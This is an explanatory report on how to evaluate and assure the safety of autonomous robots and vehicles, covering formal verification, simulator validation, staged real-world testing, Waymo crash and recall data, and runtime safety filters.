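Verifying only a backup controller, such as the emergency brake, is often the least work. The proof that the robot stops within 0.70 m involves two state variables and no planner. The planner may then do anything that leaves the robot enough room to stop, provided that a separate monitor enforces this condition.

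### What current tools can prove

How hard it is to prove a system safe depends on its dynamics and controller as well as its size. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) covers linear systems, and one tool handled 125,000 state variables. With nonlinear motion or a neural network in the loop, even four state variables can be too many for a tool to handle. The first two rows below come from Althoff and colleagues and the others from Sasaki and colleagues.

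| Task | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat spreading through a block | 125,000 | 40 units | Proved in 20 minutes |
| The same block on a finer grid | 1,000,000 | 40 units | Unsolved |
| Quadrotor reaching its altitude | 12 | 5 s | Proved in 33 s by one tool and 58 minutes by another |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 s | Proved in 67 s and 14 minutes; a third tool was inconclusive |
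| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s | Proved only for a reduced starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Unsolved |

The heat problem is easy for its size because it is linear and has no inputs. For the quadrotor, the slower tool split the starting set into 1,024 boxes. A third tool succeeded only with a starting set shrunk by a factor of 100 in each of six dimensions, to a trillionth of its volume. On the pole-balancing task, the only proof covers starting ranges 40% as wide as those specified. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps, one every 0.02 s, make the computed sets too large.

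The docking task remained unsolved for another year. Its equations of motion are linear, but its speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance to the target. The spacecraft looked stable in simulation, but one tool's reachable set grew uncontrollably. Another tool proved the property after halving the range of starting speeds. The failure therefore came from imprecise analysis, and nobody has shown that the controller is unsafe.

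No network in the competition had more than about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or twelve inputs, so none resembles a controller that works from camera images. The tasks were the same as in 2025, and the tools solved essentially the same cases, though one tool, JuliaReach, became much faster on several tasks. The training method made a larger difference. On a navigation task, one tool needed 412 seconds to verify a network trained in the standard way and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points. Developers who want a proof should plan for it before they train the controller.

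There is less evidence about stochastic systems. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) introduced three new tools and a set of simplified problems, because earlier tools had not been directly comparable. In 2026, no tool from the stochastic category took part in ARCH-COMP's repeatability check (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026, *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*).

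### A guarantee learned from data

Most of these proofs need a bound on the disturbances or their exact distribution. Figueiredo, Jungers and colleagues (2026), in *Learn-To-Propagate*, replace both with recorded samples. Their planner is distributionally robust, meaning that it guards against every distribution compatible with the data. It works as follows:

1. Summarise the samples by a few weighted points and a radius. The true distribution lies within that radius with high confidence, apart from a small share outside the sampled region, which the method bounds separately.
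2. Move the points through the equations of motion for each candidate action. The radius grows by at most a factor $L$ per step, the most by which the equations can stretch the distance between two states.
3. Keep the action only if the worst distribution within the radius meets the risk limit.
4. When the radius has grown too large, simulate the plan so far with fresh samples, learn a new and smaller radius, and continue from there.

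The radius measures both how much probability has to move and how far. In the version Figueiredo and colleagues tested, a radius of 0.1 m allows 1% of the probability to move 1 m, or 4% to move 0.5 m.

Step 4 was essential. For a simulated tractor with a trailer, $L$ was 1.21 and plans took about 90 steps, so a radius could grow 28-million-fold over a plan. The planner never found a plan without relearning, but with it the planner succeeded in all 20 trials on each of five tasks, taking 0.08 to 56 seconds on average.

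The theorem gives a guarantee of the form

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\Big(\Pr(x_k\text{ is unsafe})\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every step }k\Big)\ge1-\beta,$$

along with a similar statement about reaching the goal. The inner probability concerns the noise during a run. The outer one concerns the luck of the sample. With $\beta=10^{-4}$, as in the tests, at most about one in 10,000 teams that each collected their own data would receive a plan that breaks its risk limit. Even a plan that meets the limit may still hit something with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. A deterministic proof, like the one for the brake, has neither allowance: no disturbance within the stated bounds causes a failure.

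The limit is also per step, so a 90-step plan with a 1% limit could fail up to 90% of the time and still comply. None of the 5,000 simulated test runs was unsafe, but that only rules out failure rates above about 6 in 10,000, which is nearly 20 times the delivery robot's predicted risk.

The theorem also assumes that the equations of motion are known and that the noise at each step is independent and drawn from the same distribution. That distribution changes on a wet Saturday night, for example. Figueiredo and colleagues add that the method needs many noise samples and a good estimate of $L$, and that it scales poorly to high dimensions. Still, when noise has a very wide range, a worst-case proof may rule out every useful plan, and a statistical guarantee is then the better practical option.

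### How a proved system can still have an accident

The assumptions behind a proof can be easy to overlook. In one of the tasks that Sasaki and colleagues describe, a network has to bring a pendulum into a safe range within half a second. Three tools proved that it does when it updates its command every 0.05 s. A fourth tool, which can only model continuous updates, found a run in which the pendulum arrives too late. Both results can be right, because they concern different models. If an engineer installed a faster processor and shortened the update interval, the proof would no longer apply, even though faster feedback sounds like an improvement. In a task based on the aircraft system ACAS X, the verdict for one climb rate changed with the acceleration the model pilot chose.

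A safety proof also assumes that the robot's program behaves like the modeled controller and that the verification tool is correct. While converting KeYmaera X to a new version of its programming language, its developers introduced a bug that made the tool reject a finished proof about the planned car trajectory. That error was harmless, but a bug could also make a tool accept a false proof. Even a correct proof doesn't ensure safety if the requirement is wrong, as with the Mars Polar Lander, whose software met its written requirements.

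Suppose the delivery robot brakes for a child sitting on the pavement 1 m ahead. The proof guarantees a stop within 0.70 m. But the pavement is covered in wet leaves, and the robot slows at only 1 m/s². It would need 1.13 m to stop, so it hits the child at 0.5 m/s. The proof is still valid, because it covers only decelerations of 1.6 m/s² or more.

To turn the proof into a contact rate, the evaluator has to know how often the proof's assumptions fail. If the robot makes an emergency stop on one pass in 1,000, and the grip is too low on one such stop in 10,000, the braking assumption fails on one pass in 10 million. If each of those stops ended in contact, the rate would be 37 times the operator's limit of 2.7 per billion passes. The evaluator can check the one-in-10,000 figure only by taking measurements on real pavements.

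## Checking the simulator and testing the real system

Tests on real pavements are slow and expensive, so an evaluator should use each one both as direct evidence about the robot and as a check on the simulator that supplies most of the other evidence.

### Judging a simulator

A simulator can be good enough for one decision and useless for another. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers takes this view in its standard V&V 40 (2018), written for medical devices. The standard ties the amount of checking to how much a decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision would do. For the delivery robot, the evaluator could proceed as follows:

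1. Write down what the simulator will decide. Choosing between two clearances requires only that it rank them correctly. Showing that contacts stay below a limit requires the right rate.
2. Set aside some real runs that nobody uses to tune the simulator.
3. Replay those runs. Start the simulator in the recorded state, feed it the recorded wheel commands and compare the paths.
4. Compare whole distributions, such as stopping distances, as well as averages.
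5. Compare the kinds of failure that occur in simulation and in reality.
6. Carry the remaining mismatch into the final estimate.

Step 3 uses recorded commands because a running planner would compensate for the simulator's errors and hide them. If the machine is unstable, the evaluator should restart the replay every second or so, since even a good simulator soon drifts from the recording.

A simulator can match the real system's average behavior but still get the frequency of dangerous cases wrong. Suppose emergency stops from 1.5 m/s average 0.57 m both on the pavement and in simulation, with standard deviations of 0.06 m and 0.03 m respectively. If both distributions are Gaussian, the robot exceeds 0.70 m, the longest stop that the braking proof allows, on 1.5% of real stops but only 0.0007% of simulated ones.

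In step 5, the evaluator should check that the simulator can reproduce failures seen on the real robot, such as skidding on leaves or losing its position beside a glass shopfront. The evaluator should also stage failures that a search found in simulation on a test track, using a dummy.

For step 6, the evaluator can rerun the simulation with grip, sensor delay and pedestrian behaviour at the extremes that the recordings allow, and report the range of results. A range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure, but it covers only the settings that someone thought to vary. It can also miss errors in how the model is built. For example, *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues, 2023) computes failure probabilities for noise of any known distribution, provided that the distribution does not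 depend on the robot's state. That condition does not hold when pedestrians step aside for the robot.

### Combining simulated and real trials

Running the same trial in reality and in simulation measures the total mismatch, including causes that nobody suspected. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use such pairs to correct a large batch of simulations, a technique known as prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the estimate is

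$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i),$$

where the first sum covers $N$ trials run only in simulation and the second covers $n$ paired trials, with real result $Y_i$ and simulated result $f_i$. The second term, the rectifier, removes the simulator's average error.

Suppose the delivery robot makes 200 real passes, and the evaluator recreates each one in simulation. The event of interest is a gap of less than 0.5 m.

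| | Close in simulation | Not close in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Close in reality** | 14 | 6 |
| **Not close in reality** | 2 | 178 |

The real rate in this sample is 10% and the simulated rate is 8%, so the simulated rate is 2 percentage points too low. Another 10,000 simulated passes give a rate of 6%, which makes the corrected estimate 6% + 2% = 8%. This is lower than the 10% from real passes alone because the large batch shows that the 200 paired situations were harder than usual. The standard error falls from 2.1 to 1.4 percentage points. Achieving the same reduction with real passes alone would take roughly twice as many of them.

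Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picks up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1 and computed intervals that are valid for any sample size. With 60 paired objects and 700 more in simulation, the width of the 90% interval for a policy's average score fell from 0.187 to 0.16. By their measure, reaching that width with real trials alone would have taken over 25% more hardware testing. For a second policy, the figure was over 20%. To make the paired results agree more closely, they used the same random seed in the real and simulated trials and averaged each simulated result over slightly different starting positions.

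The guarantee assumes that the extra simulated cases come from the same population as the real ones. Here the extra objects came from a separate online collection and were filtered to resemble the real set, so the guarantee depends on how closely they match it. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of estimator with simulated scenes reconstructed from photographs by 3D Gaussian splatting.

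Simulation adds nothing if the real and simulated results do not vary together. Let $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ be their standard deviations and $\rho$ their correlation. The rectifier varies less than the real results only if

$$\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_f^2-2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f<\sigma_Y^2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \rho>\frac{\sigma_f}{2\sigma_Y}.$$

When simulated and real results have equal spreads, their correlation must exceed 0.5 for simulation to improve on real trials alone. The correlation was 0.72 and 0.59 in the two successful tests. When Badithela and colleagues restricted the second policy to easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05, and no number of simulations improved on the real trials alone. A related method, control variates, gives the simulator less weight when the correlation is low, but with few real trials its intervals can contain the true value less often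 than stated.

Paired trials also provide little evidence about rare failures. If simulation and reality agree about contact on all 200 passes, the zero-failure bound on their disagreement rate is still 1.5%. Lowering that bound to 3.2 in 100,000 would take about 94,000 paired passes without a disagreement.

### Simulated patients for insulin pumps

In 2008, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova for one clearly stated purpose, to replace animal trials of new control algorithms for closed-loop insulin systems. These systems read a glucose sensor and adjust a pump every few minutes. Until then, developers in the United States had tested new algorithms on animals before trying them on people.

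*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (2009), by Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, describes a simulator with 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Each patient is a set of values for equations that describe how the body absorbs and uses glucose and insulin. Separate models simulate sensor errors and the insulin pump's fixed dose sizes. A developer can run an algorithm on all 300 patients, including some who react unusually strongly to insulin, and reject it if it causes dangerously low glucose.

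Kovatchev and colleagues warned that good results in simulation do not guarantee the same in patients. The early model dealt mainly with single meals, and a version published in 2018 added changes in insulin sensitivity over the day. Human trials were still needed to find out what happens when people exercise, fall ill, misjudge a meal or wear a failing pump for months.

Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) ran such a trial for six months, with 112 people using a closed-loop system and 56 using a sensor and pump without automatic control. Time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with the closed loop and stayed at 59% without it. Nobody had a severe low. One closed-loop user developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous consequence of too little insulin, after the tube that delivers insulin failed. The trial was too small to estimate the rate of severe lows precisely, because seeing none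 in about 56 patient-years of closed-loop use is compatible with a rate of one every 19 patient-years.

### The order of physical tests

The delivery robot also needs tests that expose people to it gradually. Each stage in the table provides evidence that the earlier stages could not.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Camera range in low sun; braking force on wet stone | How an error in one part affects the rest | A part performs worse than the simulator or proof assumes |
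| Hardware in the loop | Whether the robot's own computer meets its 50 ms deadline | Errors in the simulated sensors and people | A missed deadline without a safe response |
| Closed track | Grip, stopping and behaviour in staged emergencies | How often emergencies occur; how strangers behave | Contact in a scenario the design should handle |
| Shadow operation | Missed detections and poor forecasts on real streets | How people would respond to the planner's own choices | Many more close approaches than the planner predicted |
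| Supervised operation | How people respond to the robot | The failure rate without a supervisor | An intervention that nobody can explain |
| Limited release | The contact rate in a narrow operating domain | Much rarer failures, or rates in other conditions | An injury, or more contacts than the plan allows |

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the robot's real computer to a simulator that supplies its sensor signals. The simulator must run in real time, or the test will miss delays.

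In shadow operation, the planner receives live sensor data and makes decisions while a person or an older program drives. The evaluator can check whether the planner detected every pedestrian but, as with replayed recordings, can't observe how people would have reacted to the planner's decisions.

Supervised operation shows those reactions but makes failures harder to count. Suppose supervisors intervene on 40 of 20,000 passes and no contacts occur. Without the interventions, the robot might have hit anywhere from 0 to 40 people, and 40 would be more than 60 times the predicted rate. The evaluator can simulate how each case would have ended, but the result then depends on the simulator again. Supervisors can also fail. In 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver behind the wheel killed a pedestrian.

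In a limited release, ten robots making 1,000 passes a day each would complete 300,000 passes in a month. If the planner's forecast is right, about ten of those passes will end in contact. A month of passes is enough to reveal a forecast that is several times too low, but far too few to show that the contact rate is within the operator's limit of 2.7 per billion passes.

A developer may also have to return to an earlier stage of testing. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, expands through closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads. After California barred its driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, Waymo told CBS News that it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone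 incidents*).

### How many trials

Badithela and colleagues note that most robotics studies report success rates based on 20 to 40 real trials. If a robot succeeds in 19 of 20 trials, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 75% to 99.9%. With 190 successes in 200 trials, it runs from 91% to 97.6%.

Comparing planners takes even more trials. Suppose planner A succeeds in 18 of 20 trials and planner B in 14 of 20. Two equally good planners with the same total number of successes would show a gap at least that large about 24% of the time. Reliably detecting a difference between true success rates of 90% and 70% takes about 60 trials per planner. Distinguishing failure rates of 5% and 4% takes about 6,700 per planner.

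Running both planners through the same situations lets the evaluator focus on those where exactly one succeeds. If one planner succeeds in nine of ten such situations, two equally good planners would produce a result at least that lopsided only about 2% of the time.

That figure holds only if the evaluator fixed the number of trials, or of such cases, in advance. Checking repeatedly and stopping at the first favourable result makes a false finding more likely. With five evenly spaced checks, each at the 5% level, the chance of declaring a difference between equal planners rises to about 14%.

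Sequential tests allow the evaluator to check the results after every trial. One such test starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half of the current stake on A in each case where exactly one planner succeeds. The stake grows by a factor of 1.5 if A succeeds and halves if B does. If the planners are equally good, the expected next stake equals the present one. By the supermartingale argument used earlier for safety proofs, the chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20. Eight straight wins bring the stake to 25.6, and the evaluator can stop. Because it allows stopping at any time, the sequential test can require more evidence than the fixed test. If A loses the first case and wins the next nine, the stake is only 19.2, so testing must continue even though the fixed test would have accepted that result.

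A safety test also needs rules for ending early because of harm, such as stopping at the first injury. The evaluator should write these rules before testing starts, when nobody has a result to defend yet.

If developers change the software midway through testing, restarting the count is safest, as in simulation. The evaluator can keep earlier results if the change, such as a new colour for the status light, cannot affect the outcome. For any other change, rerunning every past failure and a random sample of past successes can show whether the new version repeats old mistakes, but not whether it makes new ones.

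### The RAND mileage calculation

For driverless cars, the number of trials becomes a number of miles. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate a fatality rate no worse than that of human drivers. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with no deaths at all would need

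$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx275\text{ million miles}$$

to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. With 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, that would take 12.5 years. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would take

$$\frac{(1.96/0.2)^2}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx8.8\text{ billion miles},$$

or about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before release and would need other methods.

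Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the first calculation. But that calculation assumes no deaths, and *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes one from September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. The robotaxi may not have been at fault, but crash statistics for human drivers also include drivers who weren't at fault. Waymo states that it has not driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths.

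### What the driverless fleet has shown

The evidence about injuries, which are more common, is much stronger. Waymo compares its cars' rates per million miles with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same cities, using crash reports that federal rules require it to file.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
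| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent than the benchmark rate. According to Waymo, the reduction was 92% in its earlier paper on 56.7 million miles, so the result has held up as the fleet expanded. The smallest statistically significant reduction in injury crashes was 48%, for crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. These include crashes in which a human driver hit the robotaxi from behind.

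In *Rise of the machines*, an independent study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% interval: 60% to 75%). The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes.

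The human benchmark has a large effect on these numbers. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police, which would raise 1.27 to about 1.87. The rest of the difference is probably mostly geographic, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and dense districts have more crashes. Against a benchmark of 1.87, Waymo's own rate in the city, 0.67, would be 64% lower instead of 90%. The robotaxis look safer either way, but the size of their advantage is much less certain than the narrow statistical intervals suggest.

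Teoh and colleagues also caution that beating an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers does not make a vehicle "safe". Waymo replies that it lacks the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. It points instead to a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 90% fewer injury claims than for recent-model human-driven cars. The study is not independent, because the insurer Swiss Re carried it out with Waymo.

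Empty cars also lower the number of injuries without making the driving any better. About half the robotaxis in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside. Waymo answers that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. The airbag figures are therefore the better evidence here, and they show a reduction similar to the one in injuries.

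Waymo also pools results from many software releases, because separating them would leave too few crashes per release to analyse. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the fleet's past effect, but it gives weak evidence about the latest version. Suppose a fleet drives 90 million miles with 0.6 injury crashes per million, then 10 million miles with new software that doubles the rate. The pooled rate rises only to 0.66. A separate analysis of the new software would give a clear warning, because it would show 12 crashes where the old software would have had about six.

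A growing fleet can have more crashes even as its driving improves. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year while the company's crash rate per million miles fell. Outsiders cannot calculate this rate for most other companies because no national rule requires them to publish their mileage. Teoh and colleagues want such a rule, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Waymo supports a standard reporting system.

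### Recalls and repeated failures

A system with a low overall crash rate can still have a serious defect in an uncommon situation. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes how some Waymo vehicles stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because of this defect. One school district in Austin documented 19 violations, including one in which a car moved off while a student was crossing.

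Waymo finished installing the corrected software in November 2025, but most of the incidents NHTSA later examined happened after that. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the correction had worked. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school, causing minor injuries.

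The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo cars also drove into closed freeway construction zones, six times around Phoenix in April and seven times near San Francisco on a single day in May. Waymo paused freeway rides and, according to NHTSA (2026), recalled 3,871 vehicles. A separate NHTSA letter (2026) describes another recall, of 3,791 vehicles that could slow down and then drive into standing water.

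After freeway service resumed, Waymo cars entered closed lanes another 11 times between 1 October and 9 November, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's account of the company's filings, *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. The last three incidents came after Waymo tightened its operating limits on 6 November. California's ban took effect on 11 November, and Waymo also suspended driverless freeway service in other states. Waymo's surface-street comparison could not have revealed this problem because it excludes freeways.

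Waymo emphasises that none of the 11 entries led to a collision or injury, but a sample this small is compatible with a true collision rate as high as 24% per entry. A collision could hit construction workers standing in the closed lane.

A second recall in November followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The car stopped correctly at the officer's signal, but after passing vehicles blocked its view of the officer, it drove on as if the instruction no longer applied. A test that ended once the car had stopped would have counted the car's response to the officer as a success.

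Evidence that a correction works should come from the situation that caused the failure. There were 11 closed-lane entries in 40 days. If they were independent and the fleet drove as much on freeways as before, 11 days without another would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. Showing a tenfold reduction would take about 109 days. But three entries happened on one day, which suggests they were not independent, so the real test would have to last longer.

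## Protecting the system while it runs

Fixing a planner and proving that the fix works can take months, and testing will never cover every dangerous situation. Runtime assurance limits the harm in the meantime by using a separate monitor to detect when the planner's action would be unsafe and a backup controller to take over.

In the classic arrangement, known as Simplex, the planner proposes an action and the monitor predicts its result. A switching rule determines whether the planner or the backup controls the machine. The backup should be simple enough to verify, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that it need not match the planner's abilities. A spacecraft's backup might only turn the solar panels towards the Sun and contact the ground. Or it might be a simpler controller that can finish the mission, which *A Practical Framework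 for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) calls "reversionary".

### One cycle at 10 m/s

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes respond 0.1 s after a command and then slow it at 6 m/s², so its stopping distance is

$$10\times0.1+\frac{10^2}{2\times6}\approx9.33\text{ m}.$$

The monitor runs ten times a second. In each cycle, the planner proposes holding the car's speed, and the monitor checks whether the car could still stop if it held that speed for one more cycle and then braked.

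| Distance now | Distance after one more cycle | Room to spare if it brakes then | In control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 11 m | 1.67 m | Planner |
| 11 m | 10 m | 0.67 m | Planner |
| 10 m | 9 m | None (0.33 m short) | Backup |

The backup controller brakes when the car is 10 m from the obstacle, and the car stops 0.67 m short of it. A monitor that checked only the present distance would measure 10 m, more than the 9.33 m needed to stop, and leave the planner in control. By the next check, the car would be 9 m away and would hit the obstacle at 2 m/s even with full braking.

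The monitor must therefore act at any distance below 10.33 m. If the planner proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², the limit rises to 10.7 m, so the monitor needs the proposed action as an input as well as the car's state.

### Switching, adjusting and planning an escape

The car's monitor is an example of a backup controller with a verified safe region. If $A$ is the set of states from which the backup provably recovers, and $x'$ is the state that the planner's action would lead to, the rule is

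$$u=\begin{cases}u_{\text{plan}} & \text{if } x'\in A,\\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Engineers can compute $A$ in advance, so the car has little to calculate while driving. The intervention is abrupt, though, because the car goes from no braking to full braking in one cycle.

A minimal-change filter instead finds the permitted action closest to the planner's:

$$\min_u\ \|u-u_{\text{plan}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)+\gamma\,h(x)\ge0.$$

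Here $h$ is a safety margin, and the barrier condition stops it from shrinking too fast as it approaches zero. For a car at speed $v$ and distance $D$, leaving out the brake delay, $h=D-v^2/12$ and the condition limits the acceleration $a$ to

$$a\le6\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v}-1\right).$$

With $\gamma=1$ per second, a car doing 10 m/s may not accelerate when it is 18.3 m away. It must brake at 3 m/s² when it is 13.3 m away and at the full 6 m/s² when it is 8.3 m away. The filter intervenes earlier and more gently than the switch. With a larger $\gamma$, it intervenes later.

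Finding a suitable $h$ is hard for most machines. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews a filter that uses the smallest margin along a simulated backup manoeuvre as $h$. The filter needs a backup controller to compute this margin but never hands control to it.

A predictive filter requires an escape plan at every step. It searches for a whole sequence of actions,

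$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}}\|u_0-u_{\text{plan}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i\in X_{\text{safe}},\quad x_T\in S_f,$$

and executes only $u_0$. The terminal set $S_f$ contains states in which the machine can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still at the roadside. If the planner's action leaves an escape plan available, the filter passes it unchanged. After each step, the rest of the old plan still leads to $S_f$, so if the model is right the filter can never run out of escape plans. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), $S_f$ can be small and simple because the search enlarges the region from which the machine is safe. The search can also find a swerve where braking would come too late.

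In practice, $S_f$ may depend on obstacles that the machine has only just seen. The filter in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) estimates $S_f$ from earlier solutions with a statistical rule of thumb, and uses soft constraints, which it can violate for a penalty. With these approximations, the argument that an escape plan always exists no longer strictly holds.

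A variant that needs less computation, model predictive shielding, simulates one fixed backup manoeuvre instead of searching for a plan. However, it can intervene needlessly. Suppose the car is 10 m from an empty level crossing 5 m wide and must not stop on the tracks. If it continues for one cycle and then brakes, it stops 0.33 m onto the crossing, so the shield brakes now. But if it continued for two seconds, it would be 5 m past the tracks and could stop safely. A method called gatekeeper also checks these later switching times, and Kim and colleagues prove that it leaves the planner in control in every state where the shield does. To allow the later switch in this example, the monitor has to predict two seconds of the planner's driving correctly.

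### Tests on real vehicles

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a switching arrangement on a robot much like the delivery robot. It has a top speed of 1.5 m/s, makes 20 decisions a second and must stay within 1 m of its path. They verified two settings of a simple path-following controller as backups, one that recovers from a wider range of states and one that is faster. Computing the safe regions for one setting took about 100 minutes on a laptop.

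To provoke failures, they reversed the main controller's steering commands. Predicting one step ahead was enough in 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m. Predicting one step ahead was not enough on the real robot. The table adds up their results on circular tracks for three curvatures and three choices of backup.

| Prediction | Interventions | Safety violations | Largest deviation |
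|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The equations in the proof left out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration, so the real robot needed more warning. Jäger and colleagues found how much by trial, so the real robot's protection depends more on these tests than on the proof. Even after seventy interventions without a violation, the failure rate could still be about 4%. All three violations at ten steps occurred when the robot could use both backups, and Jäger and colleagues trace them to direct switches to the faster one.

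The system then supervised a neural network that had learned to drive by copying a person. In three runs on an urban test track with a 12-step prediction horizon, the backup intervened once per run on average, for at most 1.05 s, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. The monitor's slowest decision took 4.1 ms of the 50 ms available.

A minimal-change filter has also worked on a full-size vehicle. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a driver tried to race around an oval track while the filter corrected the steering by up to 0.6 radians (34 degrees) and slowed the vehicle before turns. When the driver failed to make a turn, the filter kept the vehicle on the track. This demonstration doesn't establish how often the filter fails.

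Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, tested switching between two planners on a full-scale driverless racing car in the rain. One planner follows an aggressive line and the other a conservative one, and both publish five-second predictions about ten times a second. Handing over takes half a second, so the monitor switches when it predicts that the car would otherwise end the handover outside the recoverable region. That region allows a sideways error of up to 1.41 m if the error is not growing. Berrueta and colleagues report that the system repeatedly recovered the car from the aggressive line.

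Berrueta and colleagues also compared methods in simulation, with a quadcopter that had to fly past an obstacle of uncertain size. Their switch and a backup-based filter both succeeded in all 20 trials, and the switch was 22.5% faster. A plain barrier filter crashed every time, but this is weak evidence about barrier filters in general because they had configured it for an obstacle radius of 0.30 m, when the actual radii were at least 0.66 m. Both successful methods used a radius of 0.80 m.

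### Unfamiliar scenes and uncertain decisions

All these monitors need a correct picture of the surroundings. If the cameras miss a pedestrian, the predicted path looks clear. Other monitors therefore look for signs that the planner may be unreliable. One kind raises an alarm if the current input is unlike the training data. Another measures uncertainty in the decision, for example by checking whether the planner's candidate actions disagree. *ReAP* (2026) describes both kinds and hybrids of the two.

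A planner's uncertainty does not always match how unfamiliar a scene is. A left turn through dense traffic may be common in the training data but still difficult enough to leave the planner uncertain. At a type of junction missing from that data, the planner may assign high probability to a wrong plan because it was never trained to be uncertain there.

*REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines both checks for learned driving planners, treating a decision as safe only if the scene is familiar and the planner is certain. It measures familiarity by estimating how probable the planner's internal representation of the scene is under the training data. It measures uncertainty by combining the planner's confidence in its candidate paths with a network's prediction of the chance that the planned path leads to a collision or leaves the road. The printed formula adds confidence to risk,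 which would make a more confident planner look more dangerous. Including confidence improved the results, so the code probably subtracts it.

Wang and colleagues tested REDOUBT with four planners in nuPlan, a driving simulator built on recorded traffic. They trained the planners on the more common half of the scenario types and treated the rest as unfamiliar. When other vehicles reacted to the car, REDOUBT caught 90.5% of potentially unsafe cases on average, compared with 55.3% and 65.7% for two simpler methods. Cases that only one of the two checks flagged made up 11.9 percentage points of that 90.5%. REDOUBT added 3 to 11 ms per decision.

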